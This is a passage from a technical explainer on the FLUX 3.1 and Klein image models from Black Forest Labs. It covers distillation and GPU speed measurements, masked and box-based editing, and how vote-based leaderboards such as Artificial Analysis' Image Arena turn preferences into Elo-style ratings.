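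Distillation can also reduce variety. DMD penalises a student heavily for making pictures that its teacher would be unlikely to make, but only lightly for leaving out some that the teacher would make. The student can therefore achieve a low loss with a narrower range of pictures. Built-in guidance narrows the range further, and users often can't turn the guidance down. *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation* (2025) reports that adding an adversarial loss restored some variety without making the pictures worse or less faithful to the prompt.

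BFL hasn't named the distillation method it used for Klein. Klein's distilled version takes 16 steps, compared with four for Qwen-Image-Flash and the distilled Stable Diffusion 3. BFL may have given up some speed to preserve detail and variety.

### Klein's time on one GPU

NVIDIA tested both versions of Klein in November 2026 on the B200, one of its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that usually run these models). According to EconoTimes' *FLUX 3 Image Klein Distilled Model Edits a 2,048-by-2,048 Image* (2026), the pictures measured 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The base model took 50 steps with a guidance scale of 3.5 (100 passes), and the distilled model took 16 steps without guidance (16 passes).

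| Task | Base model | Distilled model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a picture | 14.70 s | 2.71 s | 5.4 |
| Editing a picture | 40.29 s | 7.48 s | 5.4 |

The single-GPU times in NVIDIA's test of several GPUs are almost the same, 14.90 seconds for the base model and 2.73 for the distilled model, so the test very probably used the same settings. The distilled model is 5.5 times faster in this test, although it makes 6.25 times fewer passes (16 instead of 100). Fixed overhead can explain the gap. The base model's 84 extra passes take 12.17 seconds, or about 0.145 seconds each. At that rate, 16 passes account for 2.32 of the distilled model's 2.73 seconds. The remaining 0.41 seconds or so of overhead is 3% of the base model's time but 15% of the distilled model's.

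Of the 6.25-fold cut in passes, a factor of 2 comes from dropping guidance and a factor of 3.1 from taking fewer steps.

The same calculation for editing gives about 0.39 seconds per pass and 1.2 seconds of overhead. Each pass takes about 2.7 times as long as in generation, which is plausible if the source picture doubles the number of image tokens. The overhead is probably higher because the autoencoder also has to encode the source.

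Black Forest Labs reported that a newer chip, the GB300, generates a 1 MP picture in 1.7 seconds with the base model and 0.55 seconds with the distilled one, which makes the distilled model only about three times faster. Overhead matters more for small pictures, and a large GPU can often process both guidance passes together in less than twice the time of one. NVIDIA also chose the quickest build and software for each configuration, so the two times may come from different set-ups.

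### Making each pass cheaper

Better software can shorten a pass without changing the calculation. For example, it can merge several operations into one so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) reports that one program ran a video model 1.85 to 1.95 times as fast as the widely used Diffusers library, with the same prompts and number of steps and no approximation. Approximations raised the speedup to as much as 6.24 times but changed the videos. Their structural similarity to the originals fell to between 0.76 and 0.91, on a scale where 1 means identical.

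For still pictures, NVIDIA measures such changes with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS runs two pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. Identical pictures score 0, and the score rises as they look more different. The score doesn't show which picture is better. If an optimisation moves a cup slightly to the left, the score rises even though a user might like both versions equally.

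**Lower-precision arithmetic**, or quantization, speeds up generation by storing the network's numbers with fewer bits. Models like Klein normally use 16 bits per number. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses 4, which is enough for a sign and one of eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies these values. With a factor of 0.01, a parameter of 0.0263 becomes 2.63, rounds to 3 and is multiplied back to 0.03, an error of 14%. But each result adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors roughly cancel. The chip has less data to move, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits for 4-bit calculations.

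On the B200, NVFP4 made Klein up to 1.62 times faster at generating pictures and 1.58 times faster at editing them than the 16-bit version. The gains can be larger on consumer graphics cards. For the previous generation of small models, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* lists speedups of up to 1.6 times and memory savings of up to 40% with 8-bit numbers, and up to 2.7 times and 55% with NVFP4. The rounding changes the pictures. In NVIDIA's published comparison for the larger FLUX.2 [dev], a man's smile differed between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions, and the 4-bit version had several umbrellas in the background, but most other details stayed the same.

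NVIDIA's other tests on Klein started from NVFP4, and one of them also used 8-bit numbers for attention. At 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, this made the base model 1.18 times faster, with an LPIPS of 0.086. The distilled model gained about as much speed, but its pictures changed more, with an LPIPS of 0.151, probably because its 16 steps give it fewer chances to correct an early error than the base model's 50.

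**Sparse attention** skips pairs of tokens that are likely to have little influence on each other, which helps most with large images. It risks skipping pairs that matter, especially early on, when the overall composition is still open. NVIDIA therefore used full attention for the first 12 of the base model's 50 steps and sparse attention for the rest, which made denoising and decoding together 1.30 times faster. With 16 full-attention steps, which NVIDIA recommends when fidelity is the priority, the speedup was 1.24 times. Both results imply that a sparse step takes roughly 30% less time than a full one.

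**Step caching** cuts generation time the most in NVIDIA's single-GPU tests. Neighbouring steps often produce similar results inside the transformer, so the system can save a result and reuse it. NVIDIA's *Visual Generation (Prototype)* describes a version called TeaCache, which tracks how fast the numbers representing the noise level change. It reuses earlier outputs when those numbers change slowly, and a threshold sets how similar the steps must be.

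With a different caching program, Cache-DiT, Klein's base model ran 1.94 times faster at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The LPIPS was only 0.033, so caching changed the pictures less than 8-bit attention did while saving far more time. Caching works well on the base model because its 50 small steps contain a lot of repetition. A distilled model has little of that repetition left, so caching should save much less time there, and the speedups from caching and distillation can't simply be multiplied.

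The other methods also give a smaller combined speedup than their separate gains would suggest. Multiplying the best generation gains from NVFP4, 8-bit attention, sparse attention and caching would give a speedup of about 4.8 times. NVIDIA's best combined result for the base model was 3.46 times for generation and 4.45 times for editing, even though it compared against a slower 16-bit version that hadn't been compiled for the chip. Either the methods reduce each other's gains or NVIDIA didn't use all of them at once.

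### Splitting a picture over several GPUs

A company can also shorten the wait by using more GPUs for each picture. Guidance makes this easy for the base model, because one group of GPUs can run the pass with the prompt while another runs the pass without it. Ulysses parallelism divides the tokens of a single pass among several GPUs, which have to exchange data to compute attention. The calculation stays the same, so the picture should too, apart from small rounding differences.

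With eight B200 GPUs, the base model's time fell from 14.90 to 3.00 seconds and the distilled model's from 2.73 to 1.08. If NVIDIA used the guidance split for the base model, each of its two passes ran on four GPUs. The distilled model has only one pass per step, so all eight GPUs would have to share it, which requires more communication for less work. That may partly explain why its denoising became only 4.44 times faster, compared with 6.01 times for the base model.

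If the extra GPUs speed up only the denoising, these figures imply an overhead of about 0.6 seconds for both models, somewhat more than the 0.41 seconds estimated from the step counts. On eight GPUs, the distilled model would then spend more than half of its 1.08 seconds on work that the extra GPUs don't shorten. Doubling the number of GPUs again could save at most about a quarter of a second.

Using eight GPUs shortens the wait but costs more because it takes more total GPU time. Eight GPUs running for 1.08 seconds use 8.64 GPU-seconds, about three times as much as one GPU running for 2.73 seconds. For the base model, the increase is about 60%. A provider can therefore reduce latency by spending more on hardware, so speed alone doesn't show how efficient a model is.

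### Why the API is slower than the chip

BFL reports that the distilled version of Klein generates a 1 MP image in 0.55 seconds on a GB300 and 4.54 seconds through its API. The API figure is a median that also includes queueing, network time and the expansion of short prompts, which BFL calls prompt upsampling. Language models write one token at a time, so expanding a prompt could easily take longer than 0.55 seconds. BFL doesn't say how much time each part takes.

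It's also unclear how much network time the 4.54 seconds include. BFL timed Klein on its own servers but timed other companies' models from the customer's side, which adds the time spent sending data over the internet and checking whether the picture is ready. A Klein user would probably wait slightly longer than 4.54 seconds, and BFL's comparison favours its own model a little.

The four-second difference may not all be overhead, because generation time depends heavily on the chip and BFL doesn't say which hardware its API uses. The distilled model takes about 4 seconds on a GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, and 8.9 seconds on an RTX 4070, which is 16 times as long as on the GB300. The base model takes from 1.7 seconds on the GB300 to 43.8 seconds on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

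Edit times hint that the API may run more slowly than NVIDIA's GB300 test machine. An edit through the API takes 7.18 seconds, 2.64 more than a new picture. If the API were as fast as the GB300, and an edit took 2.7 times as long as generation, as it does on the B200, the extra computing would add only about 0.9 seconds. Slower chips could explain the rest of the difference, but so could uploading and encoding the source picture or having a language model interpret it.

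Black Forest Labs gives only API times for FLUX 3.1. Quality mode adds half a second to both new images and 1 MP edits. If it only ran more steps on the same hardware, it should slow edits more, because each step of an edit processes more tokens. The equal increase fits better with a fixed extra task or more hardware for quality mode, though half a second is too small a difference to be strong evidence.

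## How edits are confined to part of an image

An image model generates a complete new picture, including the parts the user wants to keep, whereas conventional photo software changes only the selected pixels. The kept parts may be identical to the original or only similar, depending on what the system does after the model finishes.

### Editing from an instruction

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), BFL's paper on the editing models it released that year, states that users expect an editor to preserve fine detail, keep the picture coherent and respond to ordinary language. The paper's approach is "in-context" editing, in which the network receives the source picture alongside the one it is generating.

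Training such a model takes sets of three items: a source picture, an instruction and the edited result. The autoencoder's encoder turns the source into a latent y and the result into a latent x₀. The training program adds noise only to x₀, and the flow-matching loss gains one extra input:

L = E‖f(xₜ, t, c, y) − (ε − x₀)‖²

To edit a picture, the system starts from pure noise, as it does when making a new one, and gives the network the clean source latent y at every step. Joint attention lets a token in the edited image's sky use information from the token at the same place in the source image. The network also has to distinguish the two images, and one solution is to give the source tokens a different value on the third position axis, as if they belonged to another frame of a video.

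This design lets the model do more than recolour objects. It can turn a head, or remove a lamp and fill in the wall behind it, without the user outlining anything. But the model keeps the sky the same because training rewarded it for doing so, not because anything in the calculation forces a token to stay unchanged.

Users can help confine an edit by saying what should stay the same. CodeReport Global's *FLUX 3 Image API* (2026), a third-party developer guide, suggests a prompt that changes a product label from blue to orange and asks the model to preserve the product's shape, the camera angle, the shadows and the background. Such instructions make unwanted changes less likely, but they don't guarantee that any pixels will stay the same.

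### Why untouched pixels change

Areas outside the edit can change in two ways. First, the transformer has to reproduce them, and attention blends values from many tokens instead of copying one. Suppose a token puts a weight of 0.95 on its counterpart in the source image, which has the value 0.80, and spreads the other 0.05 over tokens that average 0.20. The result is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. A real network has many layers that can correct such errors, but nothing guarantees that the result will be exactly 0.80.

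Second, the autoencoder loses information even if the transformer reproduces the source latent perfectly. At 8 bits per colour value, a 1 MP picture takes up about 25.2 million bits. FLUX.2's latent for the same picture has 524,288 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 8.4 million bits, a third as many. There are far more possible pictures than possible latents, so many pictures have to share a latent, and the decoder can return only one of them. For example, a crude autoencoder that stored the average of two neighbouring pixels would turn values of 100 and 104 into 102 and 102. A trained autoencoder uses its space much better, and its errors are usually too small to notice, but they can occur anywhere in the picture.

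Small errors become visible when they all go in the same direction. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast*, a user describes asking Google's Nano Banana models to replace a pair of shoes and keep everything else exactly the same, but the whole picture came back slightly pink. The tint was visible at 4K but barely or not at all at 1K. The problem began when the user switched from the preview version to the released one, so the cause may be specific to Google's service, but the case still shows why a shop can't rely on a prompt alone to keep its product colours.

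Errors also build up when each result becomes the source for the next edit. BFL's villa and swimming pool demonstration makes ten successive edits. If each one made the sky one level brighter, on a scale of 0 to 255, the sky would end up ten levels too bright. If the errors were about one level each but independent and randomly up or down, they would partly cancel and typically add up to about three levels (the square root of ten). Users can avoid the build-up by making all the changes to the original in one prompt, but then they can't approve them one at a time.

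### Copying the original back

The reliable way to keep a pixel is to take it from the original file. After the model has produced its new picture, ordinary software combines the two pixel by pixel:

output = mask × new + (1 − mask) × original

The mask is 1 where the picture may change and 0 where it may not. Black Forest Labs' main example of masks in FLUX 3.1 Image starts with a photograph of pale blue auditorium seats. The mask covers one seat in the upper right, and the prompt is "Make the seat bright yellow." The table applies the formula to two pixels of such a picture, using made-up red, green and blue values.

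| Pixel | Mask | Original | New | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the masked seat | 1 | (170, 195, 215) | (250, 210, 30) | (250, 210, 30) |
| On the next seat | 0 | (168, 194, 214) | (171, 192, 215) | (168, 194, 214) |

The model slightly changed the colour of the next seat, but the formula discards that change. The seat's red value was 168 in the original and 171 in the model's version, so the output value is 0 × 171 + 1 × 168 = 168. The formula also discards any changes the model makes to the rest of the hall.

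A mask can also contain values between 0 and 1, which blend the original and new pictures. At 0.5, an original pixel of (168, 194, 214) and a new pixel of (248, 208, 32) average to (208, 201, 123). Blending softens the edge of an edit, but the pixels along the edge then match neither picture.

Black Forest Labs offered masks long before FLUX 3.1, but in separate tools. Its *Credits & Billing* page lists FLUX.1 Fill, which repaints a masked area, and an Erase tool, which removes a masked object. According to *Flux Fill Pro*, a guide from the reseller 1min.ai, the mask must have the same dimensions as the picture, with white marking the area to edit, black the area to preserve, and grey a partial blend. FLUX 3.1 adds masking to the main model, where users can combine it with references and long instructions.

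Some systems apply the mask earlier, to the latent. At each step, they replace everything outside the mask with the source latent, mixed with the amount of noise for that step. The network therefore always generates the new part alongside the original surroundings, which helps it fit in. But this doesn't preserve the pixels outside the mask exactly, because the whole image still goes through the decoder. The mask also can't be finer than the latent, and in FLUX.2 each latent position covers 8 × 8 pixels. A system can use both methods, masking the latent during generation and copying the original pixels back at the end.

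Even when an edit is confined to one area, saving the result as a JPEG slightly changes pixels throughout the picture. JPEG is the default output format according to 1min.ai's guide, so users who need the pixels outside the edit to stay identical have to choose a lossless format such as PNG.

### Pixel restoration and FLUX 3.1's masks

Black Forest Labs' API for Klein has a feature called pixel restoration, which the company says "preserves unedited regions of an image exactly". The company mentions it as part of the API but not among the features of the downloadable model, which suggests that it is a separate program that runs after generation. It almost certainly has to copy pixels from the original, because an image decoded by the autoencoder would not match the original exactly.

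How the feature identifies the unedited regions isn't established. If the user supplies a mask or a box, it marks them. With only a text instruction, the software would have to find them, for example by comparing the original and edited images and treating small differences as errors. If the limit were five levels, a wall that changed by two would get its original pixels back, while a seat that changed by 180 would stay yellow. But the faint outer part of a new shadow might also differ by only two levels, and the software would remove it, which could leave a visible edge on a smooth wall.

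Black Forest Labs says that FLUX 3.1's mask determines "which pixels can change" and everything outside it "stays intact". It isn't established whether the model does this by copying the original pixels back, or whether "intact" means that every pixel value stays identical. Copying would be the obvious method, and the company would have little reason not to use it, since it already had pixel restoration in October.

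Anyone with access to the model could check in a few minutes whether it copies the pixels outside the mask from the source image. They would save the result as a PNG at the source's exact size, subtract it from the source and look for differences outside the mask. Every difference there will be zero if the system copies the pixels; otherwise, small differences will probably appear almost everywhere. The examples on BFL's website aren't suitable for this test because the site delivers them as compressed copies.

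BFL's wording for the previous model was also less strict than it seems. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* says that "Everything you didn't touch stays exactly where it was." Taken literally, this covers only position, so an edit that slightly tinted the whole picture could still satisfy it. IT之家's *生图AI模型FLUX 3 Image发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, attributes to the company the stronger claim that the model preserves the original at the pixel level and so allows precise editing over several rounds.

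### When exact preservation looks wrong

Changing an object in a real scene often affects its surroundings. An inflatable flamingo in a pool should have a reflection in the water and probably a shadow on the bottom. If the user masks only the flamingo, the system can't draw either, and the bird will look pasted on. A bright yellow seat should throw a little yellow light onto the seats beside it, although few people would notice if that light were missing.

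Light falling on the new object is easier to handle, because the changes stay inside the mask. In BFL's second mask example, the mask covers the grey beanie and mustard corduroy jacket of a person standing in front of misty mountains. The prompt replaces them with an orange beanie and a black waterproof jacket, "matching the misty overcast mountain light". The model can match that light without changing the mountains.

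The shape of the mask matters too. If the new jacket is slimmer than the old one, the model has to generate the strip of mountain that the old jacket hid and make it line up with the real mountain next to it. If the new jacket is bulkier, the mask cuts off the parts that fall outside it.

Copying back the original pixels can make a model's errors easier to see. A faint pink tint over a whole picture may go unnoticed, but a pink patch with neutral surroundings has a visible edge. Similarly, if the model redraws a whole row of seats two pixels too low, nobody will notice, but restoring the original on both sides of the edit leaves a break in the row.

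The usual remedy is to draw a larger mask that includes the places where shadows and reflections should fall. The model can then change those areas realistically, but the other details in them are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. For a product photograph with a label that must stay legally correct, it makes sense to use a tight mask and accept a slightly wrong shadow. For concept art, which doesn't need to match the original exactly, a loose mask or no mask will often produce a better-looking image.

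### Bounding boxes

A box is quicker to draw than a mask and can mark where a new object should go. Users of FLUX 3 Image can write boxes into the prompt. CodeReport Global describes a format in which each element has a short identifier, a box and a description, and the main text of the prompt refers to elements by their identifiers. To move an object, the user gives one box for where it is and another for where it should go. The model then has to draw the object in its new place and fill the gap it leaves.

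The coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 along each side, whatever the size of the picture. A coordinate's position in pixels is its value times the length of the side, divided by 1,000. In CodeReport Global's example, a coral card in the upper right of a poster has the box [650, 80, 940, 300]. The guide puts the horizontal coordinate first, but IT之家 gives the order as [y_min, x_min, y_max, x_max], which would place the same box in the lower left.

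| Order | Pixels from the left | Pixels from the top | Where the card appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal first | 1,040 to 1,504 | 72 to 270 | Upper right |
| Vertical first | 128 to 480 | 585 to 846 | Lower left |

IT之家 is more likely to be right, because it states the order explicitly, while CodeReport Global only implies one through its example. If so, the card's box should be [80, 650, 300, 940]. The laptop's box, [180, 180, 820, 820], is the same in either order, so a developer who tested only with boxes like this would not notice the mistake.

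The grid is also fairly coarse for large pictures. In BFL's 4,736 by 3,552 pixel sample, one unit covers about 4.7 pixels horizontally and 3.6 vertically, which is precise enough to place a card on a poster but too coarse to follow the edge of a seat.

BFL hasn't explained how its models learned to follow boxes, but other researchers have published a method that looks similar, judging by its inputs and outputs. *BBQ-to-Image* (Kachlon, Visheratin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from BRIA AI that takes numeric boxes and colour values as part of the caption. In one example, these numbers set the positions of several people and a dog, and the colours of the people's clothes. A user can then revise the picture by changing only those numbers and generating it again. The model keeps layout and colour largely separate, so changing one has little effect on the other.

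In a system like this, a box's coordinates influence the picture in the same way as the words of a prompt. The model has learned that objects usually belong inside their boxes, but part of an object, such as a tail, can still extend outside. Black Forest Labs says that boxes in Klein and FLUX 3 Image can also "confine edits to a defined area". The box would strictly limit edits only if the software also copied back the original pixels outside it.

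FLUX 3.1 Image probably keeps FLUX 3 Image's 0–1,000 grid, since changing the format so soon would break customers' software, but this isn't confirmed.

### Colours and lettering

A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour as three two-digit numbers in base 16. In #0f0787, the code from BFL's house example, 0f is 15, 07 is 7 and 87 is 8 × 16 + 7 = 135. The colour is (15, 7, 135), a dark blue.

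In that example, branches with red berries hang in front of the houses, and BFL's prompt refers only to "the building in the background". The model recolours the walls behind the branches without being given an outline. Drawing a mask around every twig would take far longer, so an instruction is the better tool here, although it doesn't guarantee that the twigs' pixels stay the same.

An exact colour is harder to define in a photograph. A wall painted in #0f0787 looks lighter in the sun and darker under a ledge, so a realistic picture contains many blues and perhaps few pixels with exactly that value. If the model filled the whole wall with one value, the wall would match the code but look unrealistic. On a flat logo, every pixel should match, but the decoder's small errors could push some of them off by a level or two.

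For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs recommends tying each hex colour code to an object, as in "the mug in color #FF0000", and warns that a vague request to use a colour somewhere may give inconsistent results. Users can also ask for a gradient by giving a start and an end colour. When accuracy matters, the company tells them to check the colour in the finished picture. This advice probably applies to FLUX 3.1 too. A business with strict brand colours could also use the model for the scene and fill in flat areas with ordinary software afterwards.

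Editing text combines several of these problems. In FLUX.2, one token covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a small letter may fit inside a single token. Its strokes may be only a pixel or two wide, and a slight error that would be invisible in grass can turn an "e" into a "c". New wording may also need more space than the old, so a mask drawn tightly around "SALE" leaves no room for "CLEARANCE" at the same letter size.

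Black Forest Labs includes text editing in the collage that introduces FLUX 3.1. With FLUX.2, it directed customers whose images contained a lot of lettering to a separate model, FLUX.2 [flex], which it describes as specialised for typography and small details. For lettering that should stay the same, such as the ingredients on a packet, leaving it out of the mask is safer than relying on any setting.

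### Several references

FLUX 3 Image accepts up to ten reference images, as Klein does, and IT之家 reports that users can specify where the object from each one should appear. The prompt can refer to a picture by its number, so a user might ask for the coat in one picture to be put on the person in another. It isn't established whether FLUX 3.1 has the same limit. In its launch post, BFL says the model "excels at using multiple references with consistency", but doesn't give a maximum number.

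Copying pixels is also of limited use when an edit draws on a reference image. A shop might photograph a coat lying flat under studio lamps, then want to show it on a customer walking down a street. The coat's folds, shadows and angle to the camera all change, so almost none of its pixels can stay the same. The model has to redraw the coat, and can get the number of buttons or the spacing of a pattern wrong. A mask can guarantee that the customer's face and the street stay unchanged, but not that the coat matches the shop's photograph.

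BFL has a separate tool for this task, which takes one picture of the person and one of the garment. The second version writes the editing instruction from the two pictures and uses the customer's prompt only as a fallback. This suggests that a good description of the garment helps the model even when it has a photograph.

CodeReport Global says that the FLUX 3 Image API also searches the web by default, which can help with real places and products. The guide's advice to switch this off is worth following for edits that should depend only on the supplied pictures, and it also saves time.

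### Evidence on fidelity

No outside group appears to have measured how much the FLUX 3 models change the parts of a picture that should stay the same. The independent rankings for editing record which of two results people prefer. Voters will vote against a changed face, but they are unlikely to notice a background that is two levels too bright, and they may prefer a result that improves the whole picture over one that follows the instruction exactly. BFL's examples are also weak evidence, since the company chose them.

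A useful test would be to make the same edits with a text instruction, a box and a mask, and count the changed pixels outside the intended area each time. Repeating each edit ten times, with each result as the next source, would show whether errors build up, as they might in the villa sequence. With a mask, the count should stay at zero in every round, as long as the system copies the pixels outside the mask from the original and saves the files without loss. The count is much harder to predict with text instructions, which most people will probably use.

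## How image quality is ranked and where FLUX 3.1 stands

The main rankings of image models rely on votes. A voter sees two pictures that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one without knowing which model made which. Software turns thousands of these choices into one rating per model. BFL uses these ratings to support its claims about the quality of FLUX 3.1.

### From votes to ratings

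The ratings use a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If model A is d points ahead of model B, the expected share of votes for A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to about 91% of the votes. In Black Forest Labs' internal evaluations, Klein led FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, an older and larger model, by 91 points at generating images. Since 10^(−91/400) is about 0.592, Klein's expected share of the votes is 1/1.592, or 63%, which is a clear lead but not an overwhelming one. Its 70-point lead in editing corresponds to an expected share of 60%.

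A one-point lead over another model gives an expected 50.1% share of the votes between them. Telling that apart from a tie would take nearly half a million votes.

Chess federations update a player's rating after each game, whereas the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis fits all votes at once with a Bradley-Terry model, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The model uses the same formula for the expected share, and the software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 60 of 100. The best fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C, so A should get 69% of the votes against C. If A then gets only 60 of 100 against C, no set of ratings matches all three results. The best fit then shrinks each 70-point gap to 47, which predicts 57% for A against B, 57% for B against C and 63%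 for A against C.

Results like these are quite possible with pictures, because A might beat B on lettering while C has the best faces, and a single score per model can't represent those differences.

Each rating also has a margin of error. For a model that wins about half of its n votes, the 95% margin is roughly 680/√n points, or about 9 points for 5,700 votes. More votes narrow the published intervals less than this formula suggests, because those intervals also include the uncertainty in every other model's rating. Artificial Analysis says its intervals may be slightly too narrow because they treat each vote as independent. A hundred votes on the same two pictures are strong evidence about those pictures, but much weaker evidence about what the two models would do with another prompt.

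### How the Image Arena works

Artificial Analysis collects votes in its Image Arena and keeps separate leaderboards for image generation and editing. The generation leaderboard launched with over 45,000 votes, and anyone could take part. Artificial Analysis has since moved to paid evaluators. According to its *Image Editing Leaderboard*, the rankings combine votes from a panel recruited through Prolific, a research participant service, with public votes cast before 1 January 2026. FLUX 3.1 came out in December 2026, so all of its votes should come from the panel.

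People at the firm write or select the prompts, all in English, to cover ten uses and nine abilities. The uses include retail, film and interface design, and the abilities include rendering text, human anatomy and physics. Each of the 90 combinations counts equally towards the overall rating. This makes the leaderboard fair to models with different strengths, but product pictures for shops, one of BFL's main markets, make up only a tenth of the result.

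The firm generates one picture per prompt at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using each model's default settings and a fixed random seed. It randomises which picture appears on the left, and evaluators must look at both for a minimum time before voting. They also see short hints about what the prompt tests, such as whether a long text is correct.

Every month the firm replaces prompts that no longer resemble what real users write, and those on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. The second rule keeps the leaderboard informative, but it probably exaggerates the differences users would see in ordinary work, because it removes easy prompts that every good model handles.

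The editing board works the same way, except that each prompt comes with a source picture and asks for a specific change to it. It covers seven kinds of edit, including replacing an object and repairing a damaged photograph. Neither board tests BFL's claim that FLUX 3.1 "excels at using multiple references with consistency", but Artificial Analysis plans a separate benchmark for new pictures based on references.

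Both boards give FLUX.2 [dev], an older BFL model, 1,000 points and rate every other model relative to it. This doesn't favour BFL, because a different anchor would shift every rating by the same amount and leave the differences between models unchanged. If one model is rated 1,050 in generation and another is rated 1,050 in editing, this means only that voters preferred each to FLUX.2 [dev] by the same margin at two different tasks.

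### FLUX 3.1's places

Launch reports put FLUX 3.1's quality mode seventh and its fast mode eighth on the generation board. Faisal, writing on 4 December 2026, ranks the model seventh for generation and eighth for editing without separating the modes. Both could be right, but Faisal may have mistaken fast mode's generation rank for an editing rank, so the editing result is less certain.

To give an idea of what these places mean, the table combines Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and its image editing leaderboard as they stood in early autumn 2026, before any FLUX 3 model appeared on them. Places are in brackets.

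| Model | Company | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,195 ± 9 (1) | 1,181 ± 8 (1) |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,153 ± 11 (4) | 1,106 ± 9 (10) |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,148 ± 10 (5) | 1,135 ± 8 (3) |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1,124 ± 8 (6) | 1,108 ± 8 (8) |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1,112 ± 10 (7) | 1,117 ± 8 (6) |
| FLUX.2 [flex] | BFL | 1,027 ± 9 (22) | 1,007 ± 7 (40) |
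| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | BFL | 941 ± 8 (79) | 1,015 ± 9 (35) |

If older models keep their ratings, adding new models to a board can only raise the rating needed for a given place or leave it unchanged. So seventh place in generation in December would require at least about 1,112 points, and eighth place in editing at least about 1,108. At either rating, voters would prefer FLUX 3.1 to FLUX.2 [dev] in about two out of three votes. These are only estimates, because new prompts can shift old ratings and the firm sometimes removes models.

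If the estimate is roughly right, BFL has caught up a lot. FLUX 3.1 would be at least 85 points ahead of FLUX.2 [flex] in generation and at least 93 points ahead of the small FLUX.2 [klein] 9B in editing, which were BFL's best models for those tasks in early autumn. It would still be well behind OpenAI, whose GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst would win about 62% of votes in generation against a model with 1,112 points.

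The two modes rank next to each other, which suggests that evaluators see little overall difference between them, but the modes could still differ a lot at particular tasks. If quality mode won 60% of votes against fast mode on prompts that test text rendering and half on the other eight abilities, it would win 51.1% overall, a lead of only about 8 rating points. So the ranking is compatible with BFL's advice to use quality mode for typography, but can't confirm it.

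### BFL's three claims about quality

Black Forest Labs (BFL) says that FLUX 3.1 "moves up 14 places from FLUX 3 Image" in third-party rankings, but doesn't specify in the text which board or mode it means. If it means quality mode in generation, FLUX 3 Image would be 21st, which is plausible, since BFL's previous best model was 22nd before it arrived.

Rank is a poor measure of progress, though, because models' scores are unevenly spaced. On the early-autumn generation board, the seventh-place model was 84 points ahead of the 21st, which corresponds to winning 62% of votes between the two. The 22nd-place model was only 17 points ahead of the 36th, also a gap of 14 places, which corresponds to 52% of votes. On the editing board, eighth place was 43 points ahead of 22nd. The rise that BFL reports could therefore be a large improvement or a moderate one, depending on the board.

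The second claim is that FLUX 3.1 scores above Nano Banana 2.1. Google's model is a reasonable comparison because its predecessor ranked sixth in generation and eighth in editing in early autumn. A seventh place for FLUX 3.1 fits the claim, but it's unclear whether the lead exceeds the margin of error or whether fast mode also leads. Several gaps around these places on the early-autumn board were five points or less, so neighboring models were often effectively tied. A one-point lead would justify "scores above", but not BFL's other wording, "at a quality ahead of Nano Banana 2.1".

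BFL's broadest claim is that FLUX 3.1 has "better quality than almost every other model". This is true by a simple count, since seventh place on the early-autumn generation board of 165 models would put FLUX 3.1 above about 96% of them. But the board includes many models that no business would choose today, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022, which has 455 points. For a customer, the relevant comparison is with the current flagships of a handful of companies. OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google all had a model in the top six in early autumn, and a customer who cares only about quality could still pick one of the six models above FLUX 3.1.

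BFL's internal results for Klein can be checked roughly against the same boards. BFL says that Klein beats Qwen-Image-2.1, an open-weights model from Alibaba, at both generation and editing. On Artificial Analysis' generation board, Qwen-Image-2.1 was 94 points above FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, and BFL puts Klein 91 points above that same model, which would make Klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 about equal. In editing, Qwen-Image-2.1 led FLUX.2 [klein] 9B by 59 points and BFL gives Klein a 70-point lead over it, which would put Klein slightly ahead. BFL's ranking is therefore plausible, but generation is too close to call. The check also assumes that the gaps carry over from one set of voters and prompts to another, and they often don't.

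### Why scores from different boards don't compare

Arena (2026) runs the other well-known ranking, and its users also vote blind. FLUX 3.1 doesn't appear to be ranked there yet. New models need a certain number of votes before they are listed, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's boards.

As of 21 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst led Arena's text-to-image board with 1,414 points, one more than GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, so the two were effectively tied. Nano Banana 2.1 was eighth with 1,305, and no FLUX model was in the top 15.

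Scores from different boards can't be compared directly, because each board has its own zero point. Nano Banana 2.1's 1,305 points on Arena therefore don't show that it beats FLUX 3.1, which has 1,100-odd points on the Image Arena. The more serious problem is that the gaps between models also vary from board to board, because the voters and prompts differ. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that at its August launch the model led MAI-Image-2.5 by 79 points on Arena, or 61% of votes. On Artificial Analysis' board, the two models were 45 points apart, or 56%.

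Ratings on a single site can change just as much. Around June 2026, GPT Image 2 led Artificial Analysis' generation leaderboard with 1,339 points. By early autumn it had 1,171. Most of that drop is probably due to a change of scale, but other models fell much further.

| Model | Around June 2026 | Early autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1,339 (1) | 1,171 (3) | −168 |
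| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 1,265 (2) | 1,105 (9) | −160 |
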